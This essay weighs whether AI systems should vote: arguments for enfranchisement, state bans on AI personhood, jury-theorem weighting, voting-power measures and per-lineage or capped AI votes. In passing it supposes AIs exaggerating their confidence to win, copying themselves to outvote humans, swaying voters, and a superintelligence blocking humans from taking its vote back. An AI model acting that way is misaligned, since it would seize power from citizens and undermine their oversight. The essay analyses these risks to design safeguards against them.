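Protecting an AI from mistreatment is usually a safer first step than giving it a vote, because a state that protects an unconscious AI wastes some effort but doesn't give it a share in making the law. According to The Regulatory Review, the United Kingdom set up a standing committee to advise Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. A similar committee on AI could recommend protections first and consider political rights if the evidence improved.

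### The case for enfranchisement

The best case for giving an AI a vote starts with an AI that has everything that is supposed to justify a human adult's vote. It has experiences, the law affects its life, and it expects to stay in the country. It also understands the law and can judge whether the law deserves obedience. A state that excluded this AI would be making rules for someone who had no say in them, and would have to explain why being human should be a requirement for voting.

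One explanation for excluding AI is religious. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored an Ohio bill on AI personhood, says that only humans are made in the image of God. According to AI Frontiers, he told reporters that a donkey would not be human even if it could speak. This sets a clear boundary, but only for people who share the belief. A secular version could hold that democracy is a way for humans to govern themselves together. Its defenders would still have to explain why a being that lives under the same laws, and can suffer from them, is not part of the group.

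Another objection is that people design AIs, so they could build voters who already agree with them instead of persuading existing voters. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubt that an AI's origin matters in itself, and cite the philosopher Christian List, who argues that a sufficiently autonomous AI is an agent distinct from its makers. But even an autonomous AI might have goals that its maker chose for political reasons. The objection is therefore a good reason to investigate how an AI got its goals before giving it a vote, but not to exclude all AIs permanently.

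Under the all-subjected principle, a superintelligence wouldn't be excluded from voting just because it can protect itself in other ways. Billionaires also have many other ways to protect themselves, and they vote. But a superintelligence's power does make it riskier to give it a vote by mistake, because it might be able to stop humans from withdrawing that vote later.

The case for giving the imagined AI a vote succeeds, but it justifies only one vote, like everyone else's. Being affected or bound by the law does not entitle a participant to half a million votes. The case is much weaker for a real AI, because nobody currently has a reliable way to check whether an AI is conscious or sincerely believes in the law's authority.

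### What the law says

US law does not treat AI systems as legal persons. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to rule out AI personhood, declare that AI cannot be conscious, or both. According to AI Frontiers, four of these states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have banned AI personhood.

Idaho's governor signed the first ban on AI personhood on 31 March 2022, and it took effect that July (BillTrack50, 2022). The law denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, but preserves the status of existing corporations (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said she did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences", according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed with *House Bill No. 1361* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2023), which removes AI from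 the legal definition of a "person". It passed the House by 85 votes to 5 and the Senate by 47 to 0.

Utah's law is the most relevant to a joint vote. *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of individuals and of other legal persons. The ban applies to courts, the state legislature and local legislative bodies, so it might prevent a city council from letting an AI vote on its budget. It is less clear whether giving an AI a single right would count as granting personhood.

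The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal advocacy group, has challenged Utah's ban in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

Tennessee's ban, which became law in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to a summary by FastDemocracy (2025). Elections were part of the motivation. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office, though those systems were candidates rather than voters.

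Other bills failed or had not become law when last reported. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) shows, and the bill reached the Senate's calendar in April. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after that. Ohio's bill would declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness. According to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), it would also stop AI systems from marrying or holding a decision-making role in a company, which would presumably rule out a board member like SKAI. Wisconsin's bill, which did not pass, would also have banned marriage to an AI.

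Many of these bills were not mainly about AI. In 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. A state representative responded with a bill to deny legal status to a list of nonhuman entities that included AI. The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all used the same 11 categories, which came from Utah's law. Their legislators' interest in stopping lawsuits on behalf of rivers is weak evidence about whether an AI could meet the conditions for a vote.

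The Regulatory Review criticises these laws and bills because none has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review the science. A later legislature could still repeal them, but a state that wanted a joint vote would also have to change its election laws, which generally reserve voting for adult citizens. Saudi Arabia has given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but citizenship alone does not show that a robot can vote or understand what a vote is.

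An AI might obtain some legal rights indirectly, by controlling an organisation that already has them. Utah recognises qualifying decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as legal entities that can sue and be sued (Utah Legislature, *Legal personality*, 2023). AI Frontiers notes that state bans on AI personhood do not address whether AI agents can run a corporation. If they can, an AI barred from personhood could still direct an organisation that owns property and signs contracts. It could not vote in a public election through the organisation, because the organisation has no vote.

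## Whether the AI's vote would improve decisions

Even if a superintelligence has no claim to a vote, people might want it to have one because it knows more than they do. This argument applies whether or not the AI is conscious, but it depends on the AI's vote making the right outcome more likely. Voting theory can help to work out whether it would. Most of the theory concerns human voters, though, so applying it to a joint vote means assuming that the same mathematics fits an AI's mistakes.

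### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing by majority between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is above one half, and that errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

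The majority of a large group can be right far more often than any one of its members. If a million independent voters are each right 51% of the time, about 510,000 of them will choose correctly on a typical question. Chance usually moves that total by only about 500 votes, so it will practically never cause the drop of about 10,000 needed for the correct side to lose its majority.

Real voters are not independent, even if they vote in secret and never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they share evidence, concepts and circumstances, so whatever misleads one tends to mislead others. It therefore rejects the idea that huge electorates are infallible. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of questions on which the evidence supports the correct answer.

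### How much weight a better voter deserves

Condorcet gave everyone one vote. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) show how to weight votes when some voters are more accurate than others. If voters are independent and both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the best rule weights each vote in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right, so a voter who is right half the time gets no weight.

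The logarithm comes from the way independent evidence combines. Suppose an adviser who is right 90% of the time recommends yes, which makes the odds 9 to 1 that yes is correct. A second adviser, who is right 60% of the time, recommends no, which divides the odds by 1.5 and leaves them at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, which is how votes are combined.

Shapley and Grofman describe a group in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. If one of the best two decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. Equal votes lower this to 87.7%, but the best weights raise it to 92.7%. Under those weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three decide by majority when they don't.

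Sometimes the best rule is to let the most accurate member decide alone, as in a group of three whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. If the weakest member improves to 65%, equal votes become the best rule. Although a voter's ideal weight depends only on their own accuracy, whether it gives them any influence also depends on the other voters' weights.

### When a joint vote beats humans or the AI alone

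Suppose the AI in the standard example is right 99% of the time and each human is right 51% of the time. The formula gives the AI about 115 times the weight of a human. These accuracies are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If humans were right 52% of the time, the AI would get only about 57 times the weight of a human.

If the million humans judge independently, giving the AI 115 votes adds almost nothing, because the human majority is already almost certain to be right. But humans share many of their errors. Shapley and Grofman suggest handling this by grouping voters who judge alike into blocs and treating each bloc as a single voter.

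Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time, and the humans form 100 equal blocs that each vote as one and are right 51% of the time. The AI's ideal weight is then greater than that of all 100 blocs together, so it should decide alone. With 10,000 blocs, a human majority is right about 97.7% of the time, and humans and the AI voting together are right about 99.7% of the time. The table converts the AI's ideal weight into ordinary votes.

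| Independent human blocs | Votes the AI should have | Humans alone | AI alone | Best joint vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,150,000 | 58% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 115,000 | 74% | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 11,500 | 97.7% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 1,150 | Almost 100% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 115 | Almost 100% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With 10,000 blocs, the AI's 11,500 votes can overturn a human result only if it is closer than about 50.6% to 49.4%. Mistaken human majorities are usually narrow enough for the AI to correct, and humans usually outvote the AI when it is wrong.

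A joint vote therefore helps only when humans share a moderate proportion of their errors. If they share too many, the AI should decide alone, and if they share very few, they don't need the AI.

The ideal number of votes for the AI ranges from 115 to more than a million across the rows of the table, and nobody knows which row describes a real electorate. Giving the AI too few votes would waste its knowledge. But if the humans are independent, giving it 1,150,000 votes would replace an almost perfect electorate with an AI that gets one question in a hundred wrong.

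The bloc model also overestimates how often the human majority is right. In the model, separate blocs can correct each other, but in practice the same misleading evidence sometimes fools people in every bloc. If this made the human majority wrong on one question in ten, someone who saw only the human result and the AI's vote should follow the AI whenever the two differed. The AI would be most useful in this case, but there would be no reason to count the human votes.

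### Facts and ends

The formula requires a correct answer, and many public questions have no agreed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parliament deciding whether to spend more on health, a decision that depends partly on what is right or fair. It points out that a standard a society has already constructed would be enough for jury theorems, which don't require moral truths that hold for all societies. But often nobody has settled what the question is. In a presidential election, the question might be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and a voter could be right about one and wrong about the other.

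Nitzan and Paroush assume that voters have identical objectives and differ only in how well they identify the action that serves those objectives. In politics, people often disagree about the objectives themselves. A superintelligence might predict exactly how many homes a new airport would expose to noise and how many jobs it would create. Those predictions would not determine how much noise is acceptable in exchange for each job, so the AI's accuracy about facts is no reason to give it 115 times a human's weight on that question.

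Arandjelović argues in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions* that AI should help replace democracy, partly because few voters understand economics, statistics or history well enough to judge policy. He notes that nobody proposes a popular vote on approving medicines. He also argues that science cannot settle trade-offs such as the cost of building materials against the safety of future residents, and he thinks this strengthens his case because reasoning about trade-offs takes training that most people lack. Training might well help people spot inconsistencies in their own views, but two trained philosophers can still disagree about how much to spend on a small reduction in risk.

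One way round this would be to split the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure in which a group votes on the premises of an argument and then adopts whatever conclusion follows. A city could hold a joint vote on whether a flood barrier would work, and let only humans vote on whether it was worth the tax. The AI's vote would then count only on questions where someone could eventually check its accuracy. However, whoever split the questions would have a lot of power. Some questions also sound factual but aren't, such as whether a barrier is "safe", which depends on how much risk people accept.

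Accuracy also varies between factual questions, and on some the evidence is so thin that even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong. If the AI could be right only 70% of the time about economic growth in 30 years, it should get about 21 times a human's weight on that question instead of 115. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that the weighting rule extends to inputs other than votes, including degrees of belief. So an AI could report how confident it was, and the rule could adjust its weight. But an AI that cared about winning would then have a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

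### Voters who copy the AI

An AI that votes may also influence how humans vote. In some jury models, other voters copy an opinion leader with some probability, and a trusted superintelligence would likely be such a leader.

Even a little copying can matter, so an AI that could persuade people would need to persuade only a small share of them. Suppose 3% of the million independent humans copy the AI and the rest still judge for themselves. When the AI is wrong, the other 970,000 cast about 494,700 correct votes, which is not a majority of the million. The electorate would then make every mistake the AI makes and be wrong on about one decision in a hundred, whereas without copying it would almost never be wrong.

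Copying the AI can improve decisions. If the humans formed 100 blocs and were right only 58% of the time, they would do much better by following the AI. But then the AI would be deciding for them, and counting their votes would add no information.

### Experiments on mixed groups

The most useful evidence on pooling human and AI judgments comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 diagnoses of these cases, some of them ranked lists of possibilities. The researchers asked each of five language models for its five most probable diagnoses of each case.

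The physicians and the models did not consult each other. The researchers then combined the answers, giving more weight to more accurate sources, so the procedure was closer to a weighted vote than to a discussion. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians all shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five models together beat 85% of physicians. Even so, adding one physician improved every model's accuracy. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

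Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to humans and models making different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, and groups of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%.

These results support the idea that a less accurate voter can still improve a group, but they are weak evidence for a joint vote on public questions, because diagnoses have correct answers and the humans were medical professionals. Two of the researchers cofounded the platform and have a financial interest in it. The researchers think the gains are probably the most that clinics could expect, because the platform's selection of cases may not match what physicians see in practice.

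The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that the advantage of mixed groups applies particularly to open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no decisions. When thousands of diagnoses are possible, wrong answers are spread across many options while correct ones add up, but in a yes-or-no referendum everyone who is wrong votes the same way.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Adding humans helped the best model least, so a superintelligence might gain very little from human votes on factual questions. If that pattern continued, keeping human votes would need a justification other than accuracy.

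### Whether several AIs would help

A designer might try to limit the damage from one AI's mistakes by giving votes to several AIs from different companies. This works only if the AIs make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do, using two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. In the smaller set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed only a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers.

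Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continued, the votes of ten superintelligences together might deserve little more weight than the vote of one.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found something similar in forecasting. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google predicted the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Part of this correlation probably comes from how Spiro measured error. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

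Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He found none, but his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. In forecasts from before ChatGPT, the humans and the models already tended to make similar errors on the same kinds of topics, which suggests that models may learn human biases from human writing. This comparison covered only five topics, but if it holds up, the AI's errors would overlap with the voters', and a joint vote would improve on the AI or the voters alone by less than the table suggests.

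Testing a superintelligence well enough to set the weight of its vote would also be difficult. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models tends to overrate those less accurate than itself and underrate those more accurate, because it marks a correct answer as wrong if it got the question wrong itself. Human examiners could make the same mistake with a superintelligence.

An AI's accuracy may also depend on who writes the question. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay on using AI to improve government, describes an experiment in which AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes to a proposal's wording easily reversed the AI's recommendations. A superintelligence might not have this weakness, but an AI that did could score 99% on a test and much less on questions its opponents worded.

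### Extra votes for the competent

The idea of giving better-informed people more votes is much older than AI. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed plural voting, in which almost everyone would have a vote and people with more education or more intellectually demanding jobs would get extra votes.

Mill also held that the educated should never have enough votes to outvote the rest of the community, because they might then make laws in the interest of their own class. In the standard example, the same cap would keep the AI below a million votes. It would allow the 11,500 votes that the formula would give the AI with 10,000 human blocs, but not the 1,150,000 it would give with 100, which would let the AI decide alone. The cap greatly reduces accuracy if the AI is as good as its designers believe, but gives some protection if it isn't.

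*Against Democracy* (2016), by the philosopher Jason Brennan, is a more recent defence of unequal votes. He supports forms of epistocracy, which distributes political power by knowledge or competence. Brennan argues that most citizens either care little about politics or follow it like biased sports fans. One of his options would restrict voting to people who pass an exam, and another would give extra votes to those who pass. He also rejects defences of democracy that rely on mathematical theorems about ignorant voters.

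Brennan's ideal voters, whom he calls "vulcans", weigh evidence without bias, and he admits that no human fully qualifies. A superintelligence could pass any exam on economics or history and still not be a vulcan, because such exams don't test impartiality. The same is true of humans, and critics doubt that knowledgeable people are necessarily fairer. But an epistocracy with many thousands of qualified humans would include people with different aims, who could outvote each other. If one AI held all the extra votes, any bias it had would affect all of them.

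### A vote or published advice

The AI could instead publish its view on every question and leave the voting to humans. Both approaches have advantages, but no known study directly compares an AI's vote with its advice.

The AI's vote counts even if people ignore its advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses after AI assistance, depending on the physician. More than half therefore remained uncorrected, although the AI may have been wrong about some of them too. Physicians also sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong one suggested by the AI.

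The best argument for a vote is that it can add the AI's knowledge without making human errors more alike. If the AI kept its view secret until the polls closed, no voter could copy it. The count would then combine two separate sources of judgment, much as Zöller and colleagues did. If the AI instead published advice before the vote, one mistake could spread to thousands of voters.

The best argument for advice is that it can make the humans more accurate. Suppose the AI's explanations raised the accuracy of each of the 10,000 blocs from 51% to 52%, without making their errors more alike. The human majority would then be right about 99.997% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the joint vote. Some evidence suggests that better information helps. *Building Political Superintelligence* cites research by Snyder and Stromberg, who found that more intensive newspaper coverage in the United States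 left voters better informed and made legislators work harder.

Whether the AI's advice would improve decisions more than its vote depends on whether people learn from its reasons or just copy its conclusion. Advice lets people accept the AI's facts and reject its priorities, which a yes-or-no ballot combines. It also means nobody has to decide in advance how many votes the AI's judgment is worth.

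As a compromise, humans could vote first and the AI could then publish its view. If the AI disagreed with the result, it would explain why and the humans would vote again. Zöller and colleagues mention a similar procedure, which asks for another human opinion only when the first human and the AI disagree. With 10,000 blocs, the AI would disagree with about 3% of results and be right in about 70% of those cases, so second votes would be rare but often worth holding.

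Under this procedure, humans could still hear the AI's reasons and reject them. Giving the AI a vote would also give it the power to overrule people who had rejected its reasons. That might be useful when they were wrong about a fact, but if they understood the facts and wanted something different, the AI's accuracy would be no reason to overrule them.

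## How much weight would let the AI decide alone

An AI with more than half of all votes would always win, but it could decide most questions with far fewer if the humans were usually split almost evenly. How much weight is dangerous therefore depends on how close human votes tend to be, and two common assumptions about this lead to very different estimates.

### Weight and power

The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of voting power in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the same one in 1965. It is the chance that a vote is decisive, meaning that it changes the result, if everybody else votes by tossing a fair coin.

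*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) shows how far power can differ from weight. Suppose four members of a body have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, so that a majority takes 15. Any two of the three largest members can reach 15 together, so those three have equal power despite their unequal weights. The fourth member's two votes can never change the result, so it has no power.

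In the standard example, the AI's single vote decides the outcome only if the humans tie. If they vote like independent coin tosses, the chance of a tie is about √(2/π)/√n for n humans. For a million humans, that is 0.08%, or one question in 1,250.

Now suppose the AI has 2,000 votes, which is 0.2% of the total. It decides the outcome whenever the number of humans in favour is within 1,000 of half a million. If each of the million humans votes as if by coin toss, this happens about 95% of the time. Each human's chance of being decisive would fall to about a seventh of what it was when the AI had one vote.

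These figures assume that people vote by coin toss. If they did, almost every referendum would end between 49.8% and 50.2%, because a million independent choices nearly cancel out. If human support is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the number of people in favour varies over a range of 100,000, and the AI's 2,000 votes change the result only when that number falls in the middle 2,000 of the range. The AI then decides about 2% of questions. With one vote, it would decide one in 100,000.

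Gelman and his coauthors checked the coin-toss model against real elections, including US presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000, elections to Congress and state legislatures, and European national elections. The model predicts that a state with 100 times as many voters will have a percentage margin only a tenth as large. In the presidential data, the margin falls only by about half, because events such as recessions and scandals shift opinion across the whole country, and a larger electorate does not cancel these shifts out. When the researchers removed the shifts by setting every year's national result to 50% and shuffling congressional districts between states, the coin-toss prediction fitted almost perfectly.

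Some defenders of the older measure reply that the people who write a constitution cannot know how anyone will vote, so they should treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Gelman and colleagues point out that a model can treat all voters equally without making that assumption, since it can give every voter the same role and still allow for swings in opinion that many voters share. Their evidence comes from contests between parties and candidates, but it is hard to see why news would move opinion in those and not in referendums.

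So the coin-toss model greatly exaggerates the power an AI would have with a few thousand votes. Larger numbers are still a concern under the more realistic model. With human support spread between 45% and 55%, the AI's power grows in proportion to its votes, and 100,000 votes, or 9% of the total, are enough to decide every question. The 11,500 votes that the accuracy formula recommended for an electorate of 10,000 blocs would decide between 11% and 12% of questions.

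Averages also obscure how much the AI's power varies from question to question. An AI with 100,000 votes would have practically no effect on a question that 80% of humans support, but it would decide one that has split the country evenly for decades. Evenly split questions are often the ones people care about most.

### A fixed share of all votes

If the AI has a fixed number of votes, its share of the total depends on how many humans vote. A designer could instead fix the AI's share at a, so that its number of votes falls when fewer humans take part. Humans hold the remaining 1 − a, so the AI's side wins a majority if more than (0.5 − a)/(1 − a) of the human voters support it. This threshold is about 44% if the AI holds a tenth of all votes and 25% if it holds a third.

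If the AI has a third of the votes, humans need a three-quarters majority to overrule it. Few people would accept a constitution that required 75% of citizens to agree before they could reject the advice of a panel of experts. Giving the AI a one-third weight has the same effect, though it sounds far more modest.

Another measure, the Shapley value, gives an idea of how much the AI gains overall. It comes from bargaining theory and is roughly the share of the winnings a voter could expect. If voters join a coalition one by one in random order, the voter who turns it from a minority into a majority is pivotal. A voter's Shapley value is the probability of being pivotal.

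Suppose the AI holds a share a of the votes and the rest are spread among very many humans, each with a small share. The AI is equally likely to join the coalition at any point in the order. If a fraction t of the humans have joined before it, they hold t(1 − a) of the votes. The AI is pivotal if this is less than half and its own share takes the coalition past half, which happens when t lies between (0.5 − a)/(1 − a) and 0.5/(1 − a). The AI's chance of being pivotal is the length of that interval, a/(1 − a). The formula holds for a up to one half, where the chance reaches 100%.

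The AI's vote matters when human support falls within that same interval. The Shapley value is therefore the AI's chance of being decisive if human support is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

| AI's share of all votes | Votes alongside a million humans | Humans the AI's side needs | Humans needed to defeat it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,101 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 1% |
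| 10% | 111,111 | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11% |
| 20% | 250,000 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| One third | 500,000 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 45% | 818,182 | 9% | 91% | 82% |

Even these values understate the AI's power in most real electorates, because human support rarely reaches 5% or 95% on a question worth a referendum. If human support stays between 45% and 55%, an AI with a tenth of the votes decides every time, although its Shapley value is only 11%.

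The choice between the two measures also matters for voting among countries or regions. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the democratic weights of nations*, studied how many votes the delegates of differently sized groups should have to give every citizen equal influence. They found that weights should follow the square root of a group's size if all citizens have independent preferences, as in the coin-toss world. But once opinion divides along group lines, a rule based on the Shapley value, which is close to simple proportionality, quickly becomes the right one.

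When no voter holds a very large share of the votes, power is usually roughly proportional to weight. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* proves for some special cases that, as the number of voters grows, the ratio between two voters' power approaches the ratio between their weights. An AI with 2,000 votes among a billion humans who vote by coin toss would have almost exactly 2,000 times the power of each human. Among a million such humans, it would have nearly 9,000 times the power of each. An AI with a fixed share of the votes gets no closer to the limit however many humans join, because its votes increase in proportion to theirs.

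### Copies as voters

Any limit on the AI's votes fails if the AI can copy itself. Under a rule of one vote per AI, the AI in the standard example could make 100,000 copies of itself and decide any question on which human support is between 45% and 55%. With slightly more than a million copies, it would have an outright majority.

The usual standards for fair voting rules do not prevent this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains one of them, anonymity, as the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Anonymity rules out dictatorship and any weighting of votes. But an election with a million identical copies of the AI still satisfies it, since every ballot counts the same.

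In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that such restrictions need not discriminate unfairly against machines. If humans could make unlimited duplicates of themselves, states would surely stop the richest from winning every election by doing so. They mention the option of making the creator share their voting power with the copies.

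This amounts to one vote per lineage, where a lineage is an original AI and everything copied from it. A thousand copies would each hold a thousandth of a vote. The rule removes the gain from simple copying. It also prevents vote gains by what Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, calls "fission-fusion monsters", AIs that can divide and merge at will. Such an AI could otherwise split into a million voters the day before a referendum and reunite the day after.

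A lineage rule is weaker against somebody who trains new AIs from scratch. Two systems trained separately on the same data, by the same company and with the same instructions, would count as two lineages even if they always voted alike. Training costs far more than copying, so the rule would make extra votes expensive, but a rich company or government might be willing to pay. The rule is also harsh on copies that have diverged. Two copies that have spent 20 years in different jobs and now disagree about everything resemble human twins, who each get a vote, but the rule would still make the copies share one.

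Another remedy is to allow each owner one AI vote. Lavi ties the number of agents to the number of citizens, and a state could apply the same limit to AIs that vote for themselves. In the standard example this would create a million AI votes, half of the total. If all those AIs ran on one model and agreed, they would need only one human's support to win. Counting companies as owners would be worse, because anyone can register a hundred companies. An owner who could choose which AI to register would pick one that shared their opinions, so the AI's vote would become a second vote for its owner.

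Giving each model one vote looks simpler than giving each instance one, since a single trained model can run as thousands of instances at once, but a regulator would have to decide when a model is new. Slightly retraining an existing model takes little time or money, so if each variant earned a vote, the voter register would fill with near-duplicates. A strict test of whether models differ would help, but language models from different companies already share many of their errors, so even models that passed might not vote very independently.

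Whether copies of a mind deserve separate votes depends on what voting is for. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes two purposes. One is to gather diverse perspectives and find the truth, in which case a thousand minds that reason identically contribute no more than one. The other is to add up preferences, in which case each mind has a claim to be counted, even if they all reached their preferences in the same way.

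A fixed cap on the combined votes of all AIs is the most reliable way to prevent them from outvoting humans by copying themselves. With a cap of 1%, the AIs would share about 10,100 votes alongside a million humans, however many AIs there were. If human support were spread evenly between 45% and 55% across questions, the AIs could decide about a tenth of the questions by voting together. An AI could still gain votes from the other AIs by making more copies of itself, so the cap would work best with a lineage rule for dividing the AIs' votes.

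A cap on the AIs' total votes would disadvantage any AI that has a genuine claim to a vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, who lives under laws and economic rules without any say over them. A cap would give Emma some say, but only about a hundred-thousandth of a vote if a billion AIs like her shared 10,100 votes. The cap wrongs nobody if AIs do not qualify for the electorate, but if they do, it resembles the limits that many countries once placed on voting by unpopular groups.

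A state that does not know which is true could start with a low cap and require a human majority to raise it. This would be unfair to Emma for some years. But raising a cap that turned out to be too low is much easier than taking votes back from AIs that already hold most of them.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Some theorists reject equal votes for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice affects their interests, broadly understood as their flourishing, so feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a larger stake.

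Suppose a new road would help 600,000 people a little and harm 400,000 people three times as much each. If everyone has an equal vote and votes in their own interest, the road wins 60% to 40%. If votes are proportional to stakes, the opponents have twice as many votes as the supporters, and the road loses.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. If each person's weight equals the difference the choice makes to their interests, and everyone votes in line with those interests, the option with the higher total of interests always wins. The total can give extra importance to people who are badly off. The rule also avoids voting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A vote is still necessary because officials may know roughly how much a decision matters to somebody without knowing which option they favour.

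Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, reach a similar conclusion from computer science. Ordinary ballots contain little information about how much each outcome matters to each voter, so without further assumptions the winner can be arbitrarily bad for overall welfare. Weighting voters by their stakes makes it possible to limit how bad the winner can be.

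Under this principle, a superintelligence's voting weight would depend on its stake in the decision, not on how much it knows. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for experts because, they argue, knowing more gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. They want experts to have influence by giving voters good reasons. An AI with no interests would have no stake and so no vote, but one with enormous interests could have a claim to enormous weight.

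They also accept voting weight as a reasonable measure of power in large electorates, where the two usually differ little. A joint vote is an exception, because an AI with half of the total stakes, and therefore half of the votes, would have essentially all of the power. The other half of the stakes would have no effect whenever the AI disagreed with the humans. The principle requires power in proportion to stakes, and votes in proportion to stakes would not provide it in this case.

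Relational egalitarians, who think the point of equality is that people relate to each other as equals, object more basically that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal one, because someone with two votes seems to have authority over someone with one. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* defends unequal votes against this objection when people have different stakes. The defence is fairly convincing among humans, because their stakes change from one issue to the next. A farmer might have more votes on irrigation and fewer on the city's buses. But an AI with the most at stake on nearly every issue would permanently outrank the humans.

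### Beings with far more at stake than humans

Shulman and Bostrom think such AIs are possible. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" if its moral status is higher than a human's. They find the second idea more controversial, since many philosophers think nothing can rank above full human status.

They describe nine ways in which digital minds might surpass humans in welfare. Computer hardware is so much faster than neurons that a digital mind could perhaps live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Evolution made human pleasures brief and easily dulled, while an engineer could design digital minds that don't get bored and whose pleasures last. Digital minds might also need less energy. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for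 a year, a state short of energy would have a strong argument for choosing the digital minds.

Their paper is mainly about resources, but under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle such beings could also gain a large share of the votes. If a policy affects everyone's quality of life for one year, a million humans have a million years of experience at stake. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast has 1,000 years at stake, so 1,000 copies of it have as much at stake as the million humans. If stakes are measured in years of experience, those copies would hold half of all votes.

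*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single being that outweighs any human with a large number of beings that together outweigh humanity. The distinction matters for choosing a voting rule because equal votes protect humans against a single super-beneficiary, which would get one ballot however happy it was, but not against a billion ordinary digital minds. A cap on the total voting weight of digital minds protects humans in both cases.

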